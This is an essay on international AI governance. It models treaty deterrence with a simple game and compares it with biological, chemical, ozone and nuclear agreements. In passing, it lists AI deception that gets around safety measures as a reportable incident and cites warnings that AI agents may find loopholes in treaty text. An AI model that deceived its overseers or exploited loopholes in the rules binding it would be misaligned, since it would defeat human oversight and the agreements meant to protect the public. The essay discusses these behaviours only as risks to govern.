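In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that developers' work can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A simple invented game shows that the two claims belong together.

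Suppose that two states each choose whether to hold back or race, and that each values the results as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Both states do better if both hold back, with a payoff of 4 each, than if both race, with a payoff of 2 each. But if racing can't be detected, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races.

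Now suppose that a state which races in secret has a probability *d* of being caught early enough for its rival to start racing too. Its expected result is:

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*

Holding back is worth 4, so cheating is worse than holding back once *d* is above one third, and fairly poor verification would be enough to deter it. But if racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, the expected value of cheating would be 20 − 18*d*, and *d* would have to exceed 89%. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent dominance is in the second situation.

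The second premise is therefore a matter of degree. A rule can work with weak detection if states give up only a modest advantage by following it, and it needs hardly any detection if they don't much want what it bans. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because his advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. A ban on building superintelligence would need far better detection than anyone can provide today.

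Political agreement doesn't have to come before the work on detection either. Scher and Thiergart point out that effective verification has helped bring about past agreements. Seismologists from many countries began joint work on a global monitoring network in 1976, twenty years before governments adopted the comprehensive nuclear test ban, and negotiators were able to use that work in the treaty.

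### Making breaches costly

The third premise is true of penalties in general, but it doesn't show that liability has to come first. Fines, criminal charges and exclusion from a large market also cost a developer money. A treaty normally binds states, and each state then punishes companies under its own law.

Liability treaties have come both before and after the rules they support. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty made launching states liable for damage, and a detailed liability convention followed five years later. The nuclear liability conventions of the early 1960s came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Basel Convention has controlled exports of hazardous waste since 1992, though its liability protocol never took effect.

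The Basel case also suggests that governments that postpone liability rules may never adopt them, because the companies that would have to pay can lobby against them while the trade grows. That is a reason to start work on liability early, but testing and incident reports need not wait until that work is finished.

### Biological and chemical weapons took different routes

In the late 1960s, diplomats discussed biological and chemical weapons together, but they later separated the two. Governments cared less about biological weapons and would accept a ban on them without inspectors, while a chemical ban seemed to need inspectors. The biological convention opened for signature in 1972 with a promise from its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and the chemical convention followed in 1993.

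The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, soon broke the biological ban. In the years after signing, it built up a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention's members could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

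States later tried to add the verification rules they had left out of the ban. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. This is the best historical evidence for the view that agreement must come first. The ban reassured governments even though they had no way to check compliance, and once it was in place, they never managed to agree on inspections.

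That doesn't mean they should have waited. The Soviet Union would probably have had a weapons programme anyway, and the ban at least forced it to hide the work. The convention has also lasted, although it has worked much less well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 189 parties and finds that none has used the withdrawal clause, even though leaving takes only three months' notice.

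Waiting for a chemical weapons convention also did harm. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran throughout much of the 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating. The 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited their use, but not their production or storage. The eventual convention provided for inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining.

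### The ozone treaties and their limits as a model

The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed governments to research and cooperation but set no binding limits on the chemicals that were destroying ozone. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. They strengthened this to a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

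They also adopted the limits before deciding what would happen to a member that broke them. The protocol left that procedure to later meetings, and members agreed on it in 1992. The protocol did give countries a strong incentive to join, because it required members to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members.

| | What it limited at signing | Checks at signing | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
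| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Warships, by tonnage and gun size | No inspectors | Some parties cheated; Japan gave notice in 1934 and it ended in 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weapons, defined by purpose | No inspectors | Secret Soviet programme; no withdrawals |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Nothing | Research and shared data | Binding limits 30 months later |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs and halons, by quantity | Members' own reports | Much stricter limits |
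| START, 1991 | Nuclear warheads and launchers, by number | Detailed inspections | Russia suspended its part in the successor treaty in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

Two differences between AI and CFCs weaken the ozone example that supporters of starting small like. First, scientists can measure CFCs in the open air. In 2018 they noticed an unexpected rise in one of the banned chemicals, and they later traced much of it to eastern China without entering a factory. No comparable instrument detects a secret training run. Second, chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, but a government that wants the most capable AI may not accept a safer, weaker model instead.

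AI can also change a great deal in the time that even quick diplomacy takes. The Montreal Protocol came thirty months after the Vienna Convention, which was quick for diplomacy. OpenAI released its first reasoning model less than thirty months before December 2026.

Finke therefore reverses the Vienna order. Under his proposal, limits on training compute would apply from the start, and the parties would postpone deciding when to relax them. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have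 time to react if an outsider began to catch up.

This approach addresses the need for speed, but it asks governments to accept the hardest part on the first day. A state that wants to race can also escape the treaty easily by refusing to agree on conditions and waiting for it to expire.

Even a treaty that settles all three questions can fail later. START had clear numerical limits and thorough inspections, yet its successor collapsed when relations between the United States and Russia broke down. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted the missile defences that the treaty prohibited. *Treaty-Following AI* warns of problems even if states sign in good faith after a crisis, because monitoring may be too intrusive, rich states may stop sharing benefits despite their promises, and AI agents may find loopholes in the text.

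### Four ways to start with less

States could begin with a framework treaty and add protocols later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests a protocol that would prohibit AI posing an extreme risk to humanity until developers had sufficient safety measures. A core group of states could adopt it before the rest of the world. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends the looser model of the 2015 climate treaty, which it describes as a living framework.

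Governments can join a framework and then do very little. Finke notes that new national climate plans were due under the Paris Agreement in February 2025, and that only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted one by September. A supporter can answer that a framework's regular meetings and shared data make stricter rules quicker to adopt when the politics change. That happened with ozone, where the first limits came within three years of the framework, but an AI framework with no date for its first protocol could easily stall.

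A coalition could instead begin without the largest powers. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected AI governance to need several institutions with different memberships rather than one universal body. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) described how such a coalition might pressure outsiders. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, as having adequate oversight, and members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

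Such a group can't inspect American or Chinese data centres, however, and its members might lose access to the best models if they tried to exclude them. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol worked partly because its early members made most of the world's CFCs, but the countries most interested in an AI coalition make few frontier models. Still, they buy a lot of AI, and a developer might accept testing or insurance to keep a market as large as Europe's. These countries could also build their own expertise. Xinhua reports that participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would give smaller countries somewhere to run tests. A coalition could achieve a good deal this way, but it couldn't impose a worldwide ban.

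States could also limit themselves to narrow practical measures. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Its members have to warn countries that radiation might reach. The convention doesn't define which reactors are too dangerous, provide for inspections or require compensation for damage. Its drafters worked quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

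The Geneva Centre for Security Policy essay proposes a similar starting point for AI, with a common definition of a critical incident and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The definition could include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, and deception that gets around safety measures.

Governments may well sign a reporting rule, announce a success and leave dangerous development alone. But without reports, states would have less evidence to help them agree on limits later.

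States can start on national laws at once, without an international agreement. Inspectors and courts can enforce these laws, and a treaty can later copy whatever works. The United States banned most aerosols containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American companies that faced limits at home then had a reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors, and AI developers under strict national laws might also want their rules applied abroad.

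But similar laws can still differ in important ways, as the EU's and California's do in their incident-reporting deadlines and definitions, and a single election can reverse them. Developers may also move their riskiest work to the most permissive country. National laws are reasonable for handling ordinary accidents and testing definitions. They do much less about a race between governments, because neither will pass a law restraining itself if it thinks the other won't.

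### Using the law that already exists

Some lawyers don't want to wait for any new agreement. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given the warnings from heads of technology companies. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale professor, used to be the US State Department's chief lawyer.

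In a separate talk, Koh described what lawyers did when governments could not agree on how to deal with hacking. The groups developing norms "were all stalemated", according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, so lawyers wrote their own statements on how existing law applied to cyber operations, including those against health care, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and Koh said the UN had since quoted the work. He argued that governments tend to accept legal norms once somebody has declared them firmly. The lawyers plan to take up AI as well.

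The approach has a sound legal basis. According to an essay in Just Security, treaties and customary law already apply to how states use AI, although enforcement is notoriously rare. Lawyers could, for example, set out how the duty to prevent cross-border harm applies to AI agents that attack foreign hospitals.

Koh's method would help most with the first question, and it could start almost immediately. But legal interpretation can't set a threshold in FLOP or give inspectors a right of entry, and governments can ignore a statement they didn't write. The method would still improve on what exists now by giving negotiators a respectable first draft and victims' governments something to cite.

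### The case against any global rules

President Trump objects to global control of AI itself, so his objection would remain even if states settled all three questions. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in his September speech to the Assembly he dismissed such control as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage AI instead of restraining it.

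The case for this view is stronger than the slogan suggests. When countries have different rules, people can compare the results, and a foolish rule in one country does limited damage. A foolish global rule could delay new medicines everywhere, leaving no country without the rule for comparison. Large developers might also welcome rules that their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. And a body that can monitor the world's data centres and order some of them to stop would hold a great deal of power. Finke, who supports limits, concedes that a single global AI project could become powerful relative to any one of its member states.

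These are good arguments against a broad global code, but I expect most of the benefits of experiment to disappear when one country's experiment can kill people in all the others. For example, comparing national policies on engineered pandemics teaches us little if a pandemic spreads to every country being compared. The worry about power is harder to answer. It is a reason to prefer counting chips and reporting large training runs to reading everyone's work, and to prefer treaties that members can leave.

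### The danger of waiting

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that waiting for the two leading powers, the United States and China, to agree is itself a serious danger, because governance will then come too late or not at all. They think enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both at present, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model weights.

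They expect a crisis to break the deadlock, as the financial crash of 2008 led to stricter rules for banks. They don't welcome this, because rules written in a panic can be bad, and they cite the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. They advise writing the texts beforehand.

Chatham House, a London institute, recommends drafting treaties in separate parts so that governments can pick the parts that fit the crisis. States would agree early on scope, main duties and wording, and leave the hardest arguments about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they approved the treaty. Crossing a red line agreed in advance would trigger a particular response, such as reporting the threat when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. The model is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that covers hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The American-led draft of that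 amendment had been ready for years before enough governments wanted it.

The plan to prepare for a crisis helps only if the crisis leaves governments able to respond, and the worst AI disasters might not. The plan also postpones the questions of enforcement and cost that, under the prerequisite argument, states should settle first. The history of biological weapons suggests that some of those questions would stay unsettled.

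But Harack and colleagues thought a complete system for verifying rules on data-centre computing would take about five years of serious effort to build. If states waited for it before making any rule, the first rule would arrive in 2031 at the earliest, even if work began today.

How long it makes sense to wait depends on the rule. States could adopt a common incident form now, because they would lose little if a few members cheated. Advance notice of large training runs requires an agreed size threshold and some way to count chips, and both are achievable. A ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons needs an agreed test first, or governments will dispute every result. The second premise holds at nearly full strength only for a halt to the most advanced development. A state that agreed to a halt would be relying on its rival's honesty for its own security, so it would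 be reasonable to refuse until it could check.
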